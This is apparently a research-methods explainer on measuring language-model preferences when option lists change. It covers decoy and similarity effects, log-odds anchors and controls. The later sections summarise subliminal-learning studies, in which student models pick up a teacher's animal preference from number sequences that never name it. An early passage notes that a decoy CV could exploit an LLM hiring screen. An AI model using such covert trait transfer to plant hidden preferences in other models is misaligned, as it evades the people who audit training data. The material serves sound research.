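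The decoy raised the target's share for all six jobs in GPT-3.5 and for five in GPT-4. The exception was a mechanical engineering job in which one of the qualifications was a degree. The target gained in that job too when the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect. For example, adding a third candidate with 1 year of one kind of experience and 8 years of the other made the target the middle option, and GPT-4 chose the target more often. GPT-3.5 showed less of this effect.

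A warning that explained the attraction effect didn't significantly reduce it on average. In GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for some jobs but slightly increased it for others. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit this bias by sending a second, worse CV.

Both models are now old and answered with a single letter, without reasoning, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current models. The study still matters for designing option lists because a similar effect could occur in a test of task preferences. For example, "proofread a letter in a hurry" could act as a decoy that makes "proofread a letter" look more popular against an unrelated task.

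### The Jev study

The most thorough test of IIA in a commercial AI system examined Jev, a decision model that runs on the servers of its provider, TypeSafe. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju fixed their hypotheses, materials and analysis code before the first measurement, then made 299,463 calls to one version of Jev.

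The tasks were to sort customer messages by what the customer wanted and news articles by topic. For each text, the researchers identified the correct label and the strongest wrong label. They asked Jev to choose between these two, then added a third option and measured the change in the log-odds of the correct label against the wrong one. Under IIA, adding the third option should not change these log-odds.

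Rajput and colleagues measured shifts in nats, units of log-odds based on the natural logarithm. A shift of 1 nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical calls, so some shift would appear even if changing the list had no effect. They therefore ran every list twice, squared the shifts and subtracted the part that this random variation would produce. The square root of the average result gives the typical size of a shift, regardless of direction.

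The table shows the results for the two customer-message datasets. A positive direction means the odds moved towards the correct label when the new option was listed last.

| Added option | Typical size of shift (nats) | Average direction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A label from an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| A random label from the same dataset | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| A label similar to the correct one | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
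| A label similar to the wrong one | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| A paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

The unrelated label is the most informative case because Jev gave it at most 0.1% of the probability. The requirement that shares add up to 100% can therefore explain almost none of the movement in the other shares, and none of the movement in their odds. The odds still moved by somewhat more than the random variation between calls (0.15–0.17 nats).

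A shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%, which matters for a baseline but would seldom change the top choice. In one dataset, adding an ordinary label changed Jev's top choice for 5–6% of the messages, while adding a paraphrase changed it for 15%.

A label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds towards the correct answer, as a similarity effect would. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev shows no attraction effect, but their test is fairly weak because a label that resembles another isn't necessarily a worse version of it, whereas the decoy in the hiring study was worse than the target in every relevant respect.

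The paraphrase is a direct test of the red bus and blue bus problem:

| | Correct label | Original wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| After adding it | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Luce's rule predicts that the correct label would fall to about 49%, because the paraphrase should get as much weight as the original. If Jev had treated the two wordings as fully interchangeable, the correct label would have kept its share and the two wordings would have split the rest evenly. The correct label roughly kept its share, but the paraphrase got only about a third of the wrong answers' combined share. A researcher who adds a synonym to an option list can therefore expect it to take picks mainly from the option it resembles, but how many is hard to predict.

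### Why would an option that hardly anyone picks matter?

Changing the list seems to shift the odds when a system reads the options together. Jev's internal design is not public, but two tests point to this explanation. Rajput and colleagues ran the same one-option test on Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option separately before comparing the scores, and its odds moved by only 0.01–0.03 nats. When the researchers asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option, its odds moved by at most 0.02 nats.

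A language model in a forced-choice test reads the options together as well. The closest comparison in the study is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which received the whole list in its prompt. Adding one option moved its odds by 0.70–1.10 nats, far more than it moved Jev's. This result may overstate the problem for larger models. The Qwen model is small, has no training in following instructions, and chose the correct label from two options only 55% of the time, so its odds may have been easy to move.

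Other text in a prompt can also shift the odds when the list stays the same. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) gave four open models 100 factual questions, each with nine numbers as options. They added a sentence about a slot machine that mentioned one of these numbers, which was irrelevant to the question. In the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a low number reduced the log-odds of the correct answer against the option matching that number by 3.7 nats on average, and a high number reduced them by 7.1. The reductions in the corresponding Llama model were 0.8 and 1.4 nats. The control prompts had a string of Xs in place of the number, so the extra sentence alone doesn't account for these reductions.

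Showing options side by side may also give minor differences more influence. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models judge pairs of chatbot replies, then rewrote the losing reply to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The models switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of direct comparisons, but only about 9% of verdicts changed when they scored each reply separately from 1 to 7.

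Part of this gap probably reflects how coarse the ratings are. In another experiment from the study, where the replies followed their instructions equally well, at least 85% of pairs got identical scores, while the models declared a tie in at most 7% of direct comparisons. When most replies get the same score, irrelevant features have less room to change the verdict. In an option list, then, a vividly worded distractor can draw picks away from a plainly worded target for reasons unrelated to what the options describe.

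### Longer lists

Jev's shifts grew steadily as Rajput and colleagues lengthened the list. They kept the correct label and its strongest rival in the first two places and added either unrelated labels or, as far as possible, other labels from the same dataset:

| Options on the list | Typical shift, unrelated additions | Typical shift, related additions | Average direction, unrelated additions |
|---|---|---|---|
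| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | +0.06 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | −0.04 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | −0.31 |

With 255 options, the log-odds typically shifted by about 1 nat, enough to move a probability of 70% to about 46% or 86%. The 253 unrelated labels together received only 6.8% of the probability. Adding them moved the odds against the correct label on average, but by much less than the typical shift, so the odds must have moved in different directions for different texts. Subtracting one constant from every result would therefore leave most of the distortion.

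These figures come from the texts, about a quarter of the total, on which Jev gave both labels at least 5% when it chose from the full set. Rajput and colleagues didn't measure the shifts on clearer cases. They also tested only classification with correct answers and left preference tasks for later work. The study is good evidence that a long list can distort odds, but its numbers can't be used to correct the results of a preference test.

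*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R, 2026) found a shift in the opposite direction in Laya, a small open model with the same type of input and output as Jev. Its lists were nested, so each longer list contained all the options of the shorter ones. This isolates the effect of list length better than comparing benchmarks does. For example, *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers lists of 4 to 32 options, but the questions change along with the length.

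Each time the list doubled, the log-odds of the correct option against a fixed rival grew by 0.24–0.54 nats in the released version of Laya and by 0.80–2.07 nats in a version that Khan and colleagues had fine-tuned. These figures are based on raw scores. The software divides the fine-tuned version's scores by 5 before turning them into probabilities, so its final log-odds grew by about 0.16–0.41 nats. Khan and colleagues added mostly related labels, while Jev's odds shifted against the correct answer when the added labels were unrelated. This may explain the difference in direction, but the two models also differ in other ways.

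Khan and colleagues also looked for a regular relationship between accuracy and list length. If the correct option has weight w and each of its K − 1 rivals has weight 1, Luce's rule gives the odds of a correct answer as w / (K − 1). The logarithm of these odds then falls by exactly ln(K − 1). Khan and colleagues let the data determine how steep the fall was:

log-odds of a correct answer = a − c ln(K − 1)

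If the competing options were equally strong, c would be 1. The fitted values were between 0.68 and 0.88, so adding options reduced accuracy less than it would have with c = 1. On a set of questions about requests to a human resources department, the released model was right about 97% of the time with two options and 83% with twelve. With c = 1, its accuracy with twelve options would have been about 76%.

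A value of c below 1 doesn't in itself violate IIA, because some rivals are much weaker than others. When Khan and colleagues fitted the relationship to lists of up to six options, it predicted accuracy on lists of seven to twelve options to within 0.6 points on average. It failed on lists of up to 35 options that mixed labels from five tasks, where its predictions were off by 5 to 11 points when a list had more than twelve options.

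Pairwise comparisons were a poor guide to the probabilities on a long list. Khan and colleagues paired the correct option with each rival separately and used the answers to predict results on the full list. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 points of the measured accuracy, but the predicted probability of the correct option was off by 9 to 23 points on average. In 22–38% of the errors on full lists, the correct option had won every pairwise comparison.

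These results come from one family of small models and from synthetic texts that a language model labelled. If language models behave similarly, scores fitted to pairs could identify the likely favourite on a list of twelve but still give the wrong baseline for it, because the baseline is a share of choices rather than a rank.

### Removing an answer that hardly anyone gives

Surveys provide a case in which the list gets shorter. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, compared the answers of Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, with those of people in the World Values Survey, which asks about values in dozens of countries. One question asks "How important is family in your life?" Johnson reports that the model's probabilities were unstable when she removed an answer option, and gives this example:

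| Answer | With "not at all important" on the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 84% | 75% |
| Not very important | 7% | 15% |

Under Luce's rule, removing an answer can only raise the shares of the others. Here the most popular answer, "very important", loses 9 points, and the odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a shift of about 0.9 nats. This also violates regularity, because putting "not at all important" back on the list makes "very important" more popular. Johnson writes that the model "might" do this, so the figures are better read as an illustration than as a precise measurement.

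One possible explanation is that the answers form a scale. Once "not at all important" is removed, "not very important" becomes the lowest answer and may take on some of the removed answer's meaning. Animals don't form a scale, so removing an unpopular animal might have a smaller effect.

Researchers routinely edit a survey's answer list. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025), which also uses the World Values Survey, leaves out answers such as "refuse to answer" because people rarely gave them. Dropping them hardly changes the human percentages. But a model may choose such an answer more often than people do, and, as Johnson's example shows, even a rarely chosen answer can affect how often the others are chosen.

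### Open questions and lists

The baseline also changes when a researcher replaces an open question with a list. Suppose the starting model gives the answers in the middle column when the researcher asks for its favourite animal without listing any:

| Animal | Open question | List of dolphin, cat and owl |
|---|---|---|
| Octopus | 60% | – |
| Dolphin | 18% | 60% |
| Cat | 9% | 30% |
| Owl | 3% | 10% |
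| All others | 10% | – |

The list leaves out the octopus, the model's most common choice, so the 60% of answers that went to it must go to the remaining animals. If the relative odds of those animals stay the same, as Luce's rule assumes, the owl rises from 3% to 10%, which accounts for the whole difference in this example.

In practice the odds are likely to change too, because a list can include options that the model would seldom produce on its own. An open question requires the model to generate the word "weasel" itself, and text about favourite animals probably mentions weasels rarely. Suppose weasels make up 0.1% of the open answers, so that the odds of owl to weasel are 30 to 1. When both words are in the prompt, the model only has to choose between them, and the odds might be even, as in the earlier example. The open question measures how readily the model produces an answer as well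 as how that answer compares with the alternatives.

Researchers can compare the two formats directly. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) includes a method that collects a free answer, then uses a second prompt to ask whether it expresses a preference for exactly one of the listed options. In the animal example, 70% of the open answers would match nothing on the list. If the researcher sets these aside, the remaining answers split 60%, 30% and 10% between the dolphin, the cat and the owl. The same split in a forced choice would suggest that the list had only removed the other animals, while a different split would suggest that the format had also changed the relative odds of these three.

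The comparison requires many more answers when the options are unpopular. A thousand open answers would contain about 30 owls and perhaps one weasel, whereas a thousand forced choices between weasel, cat and owl would contain about 200 owls and 200 weasels.

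## How can a real change in preference be measured when the option list differs?

Suppose that fine-tuning triples the owl's weight in the animal example, from 1 to 3, and leaves the other weights alone. The owl's share rises on both lists, but by different amounts:

| List | Owl before training | Owl after training | Gain | Rise in owl-to-cat log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, cat, owl | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 1.10 |
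| Weasel, cat, owl | 20% | 43% | 23 points | 1.10 |

A researcher who used the dolphin list before training and the weasel list afterwards would report that the owl's share rose from 10% to 43%. Of those 33 points, 10 come from the new list. With the lists the other way round, the owl's share would rise only from 20% to 25%, which would hide most of the training effect. The log-odds of the owl against the cat go from −1.10 to 0 whichever lists the researcher compares, so using them avoids both mistakes.

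The log-odds work in this example because it follows Luce's rule. Real models often break that rule, so the safest controls don't rely on it.

### Measuring the starting model again

The most reliable control is to give the starting model every list that the trained model gets. Let L_before(S) and L_after(S) be the owl-to-cat log-odds of the two models on list S. If the researcher switches from list S₁ to list S₂, the total change splits into two parts:

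L_after(S₂) − L_before(S₁) = [L_after(S₂) − L_before(S₂)] + [L_before(S₂) − L_before(S₁)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of training, measured on the new list. The right-hand bracket is the effect of the new list on the starting model, which takes one extra run of that model on S₂ to measure. The change in shares splits the same way, with 23 points from training and 10 from the list. Because the split uses only subtraction, it holds no matter how the model's choices depend on the options.

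The extra run has to use the same prompt, temperature, option orders and treatment of refusals. A hosted model may also change between runs, so in their study of Jev, Rajput and colleagues set their program to stop if the provider returned a different version. They also repeated 15,000 calls at the end and found that the log-odds had changed by only 0.001 nats on average. If the provider has withdrawn the starting model, a researcher has to use a weaker control.

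### Keeping one fixed list

Using the same list throughout makes the right-hand bracket zero with no extra work. But the result applies only to that list, and another list might have given a different answer.

Research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait by training on outputs that never mention the trait, often uses fixed lists of options. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They trained a "student" model on those numbers, then scored its preferences over 16 animals, which they had chosen from ordinary models' answers before running the experiments with animal-loving teachers.

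For each animal, Dong and colleagues calculated how much higher it scored in the student than in a control model, whose teacher had no assigned animal. They then compared the target's gain with the gains of the other 15:

margin = gain of the target − largest gain of any other animal

The margin was positive for only 2 of the 16 targets when the students trained on 1,000 examples, but for 14 when they trained on 40,000. In the smaller runs, the students' preference often shifted towards a related animal instead. For example, students could shift towards the lion when their teacher preferred another big cat, or towards the whale when their teacher preferred dolphins.

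If training increases a model's preference for both tigers and lions, a list without lions may make the change look specific to tigers. Even with a good list, a positive margin means only that the target gained more than the other animals on the list.

Fixing the list in advance also prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering distractors after they have seen the results.

### Keeping an anchor option

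If the list has to change, for example because a product on it no longer exists, a researcher can keep at least one option on every list as an anchor and report the target's log-odds against it. The cat is the anchor in the owl example.

An anchor needs enough picks to give a precise result. If a model picks the owl n_owl times and the cat n_cat times, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately

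√(1/n_owl + 1/n_cat)

On the dolphin list, 1,000 answers from the starting model would include about 100 owls and 300 cats, which would give a standard error of 0.12. With an anchor that the model picks only 10 times, the standard error would be 0.33.

Kim and Choi (2026) used a related measure in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to write made-up words or numbers, using scores from a judge model that they had made to prefer one animal. In a matching run, the judge preferred a different animal. They then asked each trained model about its preferences and compared the probabilities of the two animals' names, such as otter and beaver, as the next word in its answer.

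The effects were small. In Kim and Choi's example of their scale, the odds between the two names differ by about 7% between the matching runs, or 0.07 nats in log-odds. Adding one unrelated option moved Jev's log-odds by about 0.2 nats. Jev is a different system and did a different task, but the comparison suggests that a change of list could easily hide an effect this small.

An anchor is useful only if training doesn't change its weight. If training cut the cat's weight from 3 to 1 and left the owl's unchanged, the owl-to-cat log-odds would rise by the same 1.10. Kim and Choi rescored all twelve animals in their study and report that this rules out a general shift in animal names. Close relatives of the target make poor anchors because training may change their weights too. If training tripled the weights of both the tiger and the lion, the odds between them wouldn't change.

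### When the anchor fails

An anchor doesn't remove the effect of a new list if the list changes the odds themselves, and the resulting error can be large. In the small Qwen model that Rajput and colleagues compared with Jev, the typical shift from adding one option reached 1.10 nats, which is equivalent to tripling the owl's weight.

A second anchor can reveal the problem. Add a horse with a weight of 2 to both animal lists, and suppose that the weasel takes picks mainly from the cat, so that the cat's weight falls from 3 to 2 whenever the weasel is present. Training again triples the owl's weight. A researcher who changes lists would see this:

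| Odds | Starting model, dolphin list | Trained model, weasel list | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owl to cat | 1 to 3 | 3 to 2 | +1.50 |
| Owl to horse | 1 to 2 | 3 to 2 | +1.10 |
| Cat to horse | 3 to 2 | 1 to 1 | −0.41 |

A researcher who used only the cat as an anchor would conclude that the owl had become 4.5 times as attractive. Using the horse gives the correct figure of 3. The difference between these figures shows that the attractiveness of something besides the owl has changed, but not whether it was the cat or the horse. A third anchor would help to settle this, because the anchor that changed would give a different figure from the other two.

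Training could also have caused the disagreement by making cats less attractive to the model. Giving the trained model the old list, which included the dolphin, would distinguish the two explanations. If its cat-to-horse odds on that list are still 3 to 2, the disagreement was caused by the weasel's presence on the new list.

Agreement between the anchors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can all be wrong by the same amount. If the weasel doubled the owl's weight and affected nothing else, every anchor would show a rise of 1.79 (ln 6). To detect this error, one would have to run the starting model on the weasel list.

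### How exam boards handle the same problem

Exam boards face a similar difficulty when two groups of students take different versions of a test. A higher average on one version could mean better students or easier questions. Psychometricians often solve this by putting some of the same questions on both versions, a method called common-item equating.

In the Rasch model, a standard model for test results, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. As with Bradley–Terry scores, the zero point is arbitrary, so it may differ when psychometricians fit two versions of a test separately. If every shared question's difficulty is 0.3 higher on the second version (0.5 instead of 0.2, for example), subtracting 0.3 from all of that version's difficulties and abilities makes the results comparable.

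If one shared question is 1.2 higher while the rest are 0.3 higher, that question has probably changed in some other way. It may have leaked or moved to the end of the test, when students were tired. Psychometricians look for such questions and may leave them out when they calculate the adjustment.

The same method works for option lists. A researcher can fit scores on each list, check that the anchors keep their distances from one another, drop any that don't, and report

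owl's score − average score of the remaining anchors

However, the assumption behind it is more likely to fail for option lists. Students mostly answer exam questions one at a time, whereas a language model reads all the options together and must pick one over the others. An exam can also include dozens of shared questions, but a list of five animals has room for only two or three anchors.

### Rotating random lists

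Researchers can also use many lists. A pool of 16 animals gives 1,365 lists of five that include the owl. A researcher could draw 100 of them at random, give each one to both models, and average the changes. Rajput and colleagues suggest averaging over random subsets of options to estimate scores that don't depend on a particular list, but they haven't tested it.

The starting model and the trained model should get the same random lists of options. Subtracting the starting model's result on each list from the trained model's removes that list's effect on the starting model, and averaging the differences shows how training affected choices across the whole pool of options. If each model gets its own random lists, the list effects cancel only approximately, and only if there are many lists.

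The margin of error has to reflect how much the results vary between lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) illustrates this with questions instead of lists. It tested whether models pick up animal preferences from paraphrases of unrelated text, sampling 200 answers to each of 50 questions and comparing the models question by question. Preference for elephants rose 2.6 points, which was statistically significant (p = 0.002), while preference for owls rose 3.6 points, which was not (p = 0.131), presumably because the owl gain varied more from question to question. Treating all 10,000 answers as independent would have hidden this variation and made the owl result look far more certain.

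The average still depends on the pool. If the pool is mostly popular animals, the owl will have a low average share before and after training.

### Does the training effect depend on the list?

Once both models have answered on at least two lists, a researcher can check whether training had the same effect on each:

D = [L_after(S₂) − L_before(S₂)] − [L_after(S₁) − L_before(S₁)]

If D is close to zero, one figure can describe the effect on both lists. D should be calculated from log-odds, not shares. In the owl example D is 0, but the same calculation with shares gives 8 points (23 minus 15) because the owl starts from a different share on each list.

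This check needs a lot of data because it combines the errors of four measurements. With 1,000 answers per model on each list, the 95% margin of error for D in the owl example is about 0.35 nats, so the check could miss a shift as large as the one an ordinary added label caused in Jev. Reducing the margin to 0.1 nats would take about 12,500 answers per model on each list. For open-weight models that answer without reasoning, reading the probabilities directly avoids the need for so many answers.

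If D is clearly different from zero, the report should give the effect for each list. Averaging the two effects could hide an important result, such as a model that now prefers owls to weasels but not to dolphins.

### Choosing the distractors

Distractors determine how much room the target has to move. Under Luce's rule, tripling the target's weight has very different effects at different baselines:

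| Share before training | Share after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 37% | 64% | 27 points |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 points |

A baseline between 20% and 60% would give a gain of at least 21 points. The same change is easy to miss when the baseline is near 0% or 100%. The log-odds rise by 1.10 in every row, but at a baseline of 1%, a sample of 200 answers would include only about two picks of the target, too few to estimate the odds well.

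A dominant favourite pushes every other option's share towards 0%. Adding an octopus with a weight of 90 to the dolphin list, for example, would cut the owl's share from 10% to 1%. Listing the owl with animals that the model hardly ever picks would have the opposite effect and could push its share towards 100%. A short pilot with the starting model reveals both problems.

Near-synonyms in the option list can make the measured effect too small. If "barn owl" appears beside "owl", some of the gain from training may go to "barn owl". Rajput and colleagues advise removing near-duplicates and warn against padding the list with options from unrelated subjects, which lowered Jev's accuracy. A related but distinct animal, such as a lion on a list for testing a preference for tigers, can be worth including to measure how specific the new preference is.

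In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told a judge model to love cats, lions or pandas, had it select number sequences written by a neutral model, and trained the neutral model on those selections. They chose these three animals because the judge already had a measurable preference for each, which helps to avoid a floor effect. They added a phoenix and a penguin to the multiple-choice test as distractors to reduce spurious signals, require a clearer preference and prevent ceiling effects.

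These are sensible aims, but Magistrali and colleagues report no test of whether the two extra animals achieved them. Under Luce's rule, adding a phoenix that gets 1% of the picks would hardly lower a high baseline. Running the starting model with and without the extra animals would show how much they lowered the targets' shares and whether they changed the odds between cats, lions and pandas.

The comparisons within the study are still fair, because the trained and control models chose from the same animals. With one training method, the model trained on the judge's selections gave the target animal a higher probability than the control model did on 96% of questions for lions and 80% for cats, but only 44% for pandas.

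*Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (Wong, 2025) includes a replication with Google's Gemma 2 models. Wong generally chose targets from the five to ten animals that the starting model named most often, but skipped the top two because they were far ahead of the rest. This left targets that were familiar to the model but not already strongly preferred.

The two favourites were excluded as training targets, but the questions were open, so they could still appear as answers and take up a large part of the total. If someone repeated the test with a list of options that left them out, the remaining animals would start from higher shares, and the results would not be comparable with Wong's.

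### Scoring each option separately

Asking a separate yes/no question about each animal, such as "Do you like owls?", avoids the list, which is why this method kept Jev's odds stable. But when Rajput and colleagues took the option with the highest "yes" probability as Jev's answer, it was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's choice from a list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% for yes/no questions and 84.9% for the list. Counting every tie as correct still left the yes/no method well behind, so ties don't explain the gap.

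Preferences have no correct answer, so this loss doesn't apply to them directly, but it does suggest that separate questions are worse at distinguishing the best option from strong rivals. A model might say yes to owls 95% of the time and to dolphins 96% of the time, yet pick dolphins over owls in six out of seven direct comparisons. A 95% yes rate also leaves little room to measure an increase.

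Tripathi and colleagues note that separate ratings are hard to calibrate because raters may use the same scale differently. This problem could also affect a comparison of a model before and after training. If training makes the model more agreeable, it may say yes to every animal more often. Subtracting the log-odds of "yes" for an anchor animal from the log-odds for each of the others would remove an increase that is equal for all of them.

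A researcher with access to token probabilities can also score each name as an answer to an open question. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) uses 55 animals as candidate answers to prompts such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word." The prompt doesn't list the candidates, so adding a 56th can't change the odds between owl and cat. Adding up the probabilities of variants such as "owl", "Owl" and "owls" helps prevent a change in capitalisation from being mistaken for a change in preference.

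These scores may detect changes that do not show up in the model's choices. In four of Kim and Choi's experiments with Llama, training shifted the odds between the two animals' names, but each animal's share of the sampled forced-choice answers changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Choices from a shared list are the better main measure of preferences, and yes/no questions are a useful check. If the model's yes/no answers also favour the owl more after training, the list is unlikely to have caused the shift.

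### What a report should include

To let readers check the baseline, a report should give:

- the full text of every prompt and option list, including any system prompt, and how the order and labels varied
- how and when the researchers chose the options, including any they tried and dropped
- the exact model versions, the temperature, whether the models reasoned before answering, and the number of answers and refusals on each list
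- the share of every option, for both the starting model and the trained model, on each list
- the log-odds of the target against each anchor, with confidence intervals that account for variation between questions or lists

The shares of the other options matter most for checking a claim, though they are easy to leave out. A reader can conclude little from the owl's rise from 10% to 43% alone. If the report also shows that a weasel replaced the dolphin in the option list and that the cat's share went from 30% to 43%, the reader can work out that the owl's odds against the cat tripled. The reader can also ask what the starting model picks from the list with the weasel.

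## How do experiments show that training caused a change in preference?

If the starting model and the trained model choose from the same list of options, the list can't be the cause of a shift, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training mattered. Fine-tuning on almost anything can change a model's answers. A researcher who claims that certain data taught a model to favour owls therefore needs a control model, a copy of the starting model trained in the same way on data that lack the trait.

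Research on subliminal learning provides the clearest examples, because researchers usually train a model on data that never mention animals and then ask for its favourite animal. Most of these studies use open questions with one-word answers, but their controls also work for forced-choice tests.

### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described the effect, and *Nature* published a journal version in 2026. Their main experiment had five steps:

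1. They gave the teacher a system prompt telling it that it loved owls and thought about them all the time.
2. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, so that only numbers remained.
4. They fine-tuned the starting model on these numbers, without the system prompt, to produce the student.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings and counted how often it named owls.

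*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* reports that student models whose teachers preferred owls picked owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Cloud and colleagues found similar effects for other animals and for trees, and also when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

Each comparison in such an experiment tests a different explanation for the rise:

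| Comparison with the owl-trained student | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The starting model | The model already named owls this often |
| A student of a teacher without the trait | Any fine-tuning on lists of numbers makes owls more popular |
| A student of a teacher that loves another animal | Any animal-loving teacher makes owls more popular |
| A student built on a different model | The numbers contain hints that any model could pick up |

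Cloud and colleagues' main chart includes the starting model and a student trained on numbers the starting model generated without a system prompt. That student's training data had the same format as the other students' data, so comparing this student with the starting model shows whether practice at writing short lists changes how a model answers one-word questions.

Training can cause large changes in a model's answers that are unrelated to the trait being tested. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred cats. With one training setting, the student named cats in 1.4% of answers, down from 9.5% in the starting model. The teacher's preference for cats can't explain that drop, so some other effect of the training probably caused it.

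### Subtracting the control

Suppose a model names owls in 12% of its answers before training. That share rises to 48% after training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, and to 20% after training on numbers from a teacher without that trait.

| Model | Owl share | Log-odds of owl against all other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12% | −1.99 |
| Control student | 20% | −1.39 |
| Student of the owl-loving teacher | 48% | −0.08 |

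The owl share rose by 36 points in total. Training on numbers as such accounts for 8 of them, which leaves 28 for the trait. This calculation is called difference-in-differences:

(48 − 12) − (20 − 12) = 28

The trait accounts for about two thirds of the rise in log-odds (1.3 of 1.9), but more than three quarters of the rise in points. These fractions differ because subtracting shares assumes that training on numbers would have added 8 points whatever else the student learned, while subtracting log-odds assumes that it would have multiplied the odds by the same factor. The control student can't show which assumption is right, so a report should give all three shares.

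The 12% starting rate cancels out of the calculation because both students began as the same model, but readers still need it to interpret the result. If the control student had fallen to 4% and the other student had stayed at 12%, the difference would be 8 points in favour of the trait data, even though neither student named owls more often than before.

If the students start from different models, their baselines no longer cancel. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports one such experiment, in which researchers added random noise to a model's weights, used the noisy copy as both teacher and student, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The noise made the transfer of animal preferences 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared each noisy student with its own noisy starting model, so a preference that came from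 the noise would not count as transfer.

### Students built on a different model

Numbers generated by a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of students based on the same model, but not of students based on Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues take this as evidence that the numbers contain model-specific patterns rather than generally meaningful hints about owls. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

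A geometric argument explains why a shared starting point might matter. In the version that Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give, fine-tuning moves the teacher's weights a small distance ε from the starting model in a direction Δ, which has length 1. Training on the teacher's output then changes the student's weights by δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

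|δ|² − 2ε (δ · Δ)

If a training step moves the student's weights partly in the teacher's direction and is small enough, the student ends up closer to the teacher and may acquire some of its preferences. Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards it, provided that the two share their initial weights. The argument fits fine-tuned teachers better than prompted ones, because a system prompt doesn't change the teacher's weights.

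Later work weakened the claim that preferences pass only between copies of one model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose developers had varied the initial weights and the order of the training data. They counted how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than every one of the control students did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
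|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

The medians leave out students that failed to beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain. Tang and colleagues used a permutation test to estimate how many students would beat every control by chance. The test repeatedly shuffles the labels marking which students are controls. With different weights and data order, 5,010 students beat every control, while in 95% of the shuffles no more than 586 did.

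Traits can therefore transfer between different models, at least in these small models, but the effect is usually much weaker. A student built on another model is a useful control for a large effect, but a gain of a point or two in that student doesn't show that the data contain disguised references to the trait.

Tang and colleagues also tested which feature of the numbers carries the preference. From the biased teacher's answers, they kept only how often each number came first, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In three versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, these lists retained 40–92% of the original transfer between copies of the same model. In four OLMo models, they retained only 5–36%. A preference can thus be passed on by making a few numbers slightly too common, even though no reader would connect those numbers with an animal.

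### Making the control differ in only one way

Cloud and colleagues' control teacher had no system prompt, so it lacked both the owl-loving teacher's preference for owls and any instructions about its personality. Some of the effect could come from the lack of instructions. Later studies gave the control teacher a treatment of its own.

Hatami and colleagues tested for such a change in models that process both images and text. They fine-tuned one teacher model on 2,000 pairs of animal photographs, always rewarding the choice of a target animal such as the panda. They trained a control teacher on the same pairs and questions, but the target was the labelled choice exactly half the time, balanced across positions and prompts. Both teachers therefore practised choosing between animals, but only the first learned to prefer the target.

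The teachers then counted coloured shapes in unrelated images and wrote random numbers from a range that depended on the count. The researchers kept an image only if both teachers had counted correctly and followed the format. The two groups of students therefore trained on the same 8,000 images and instructions, and only the numbers differed.

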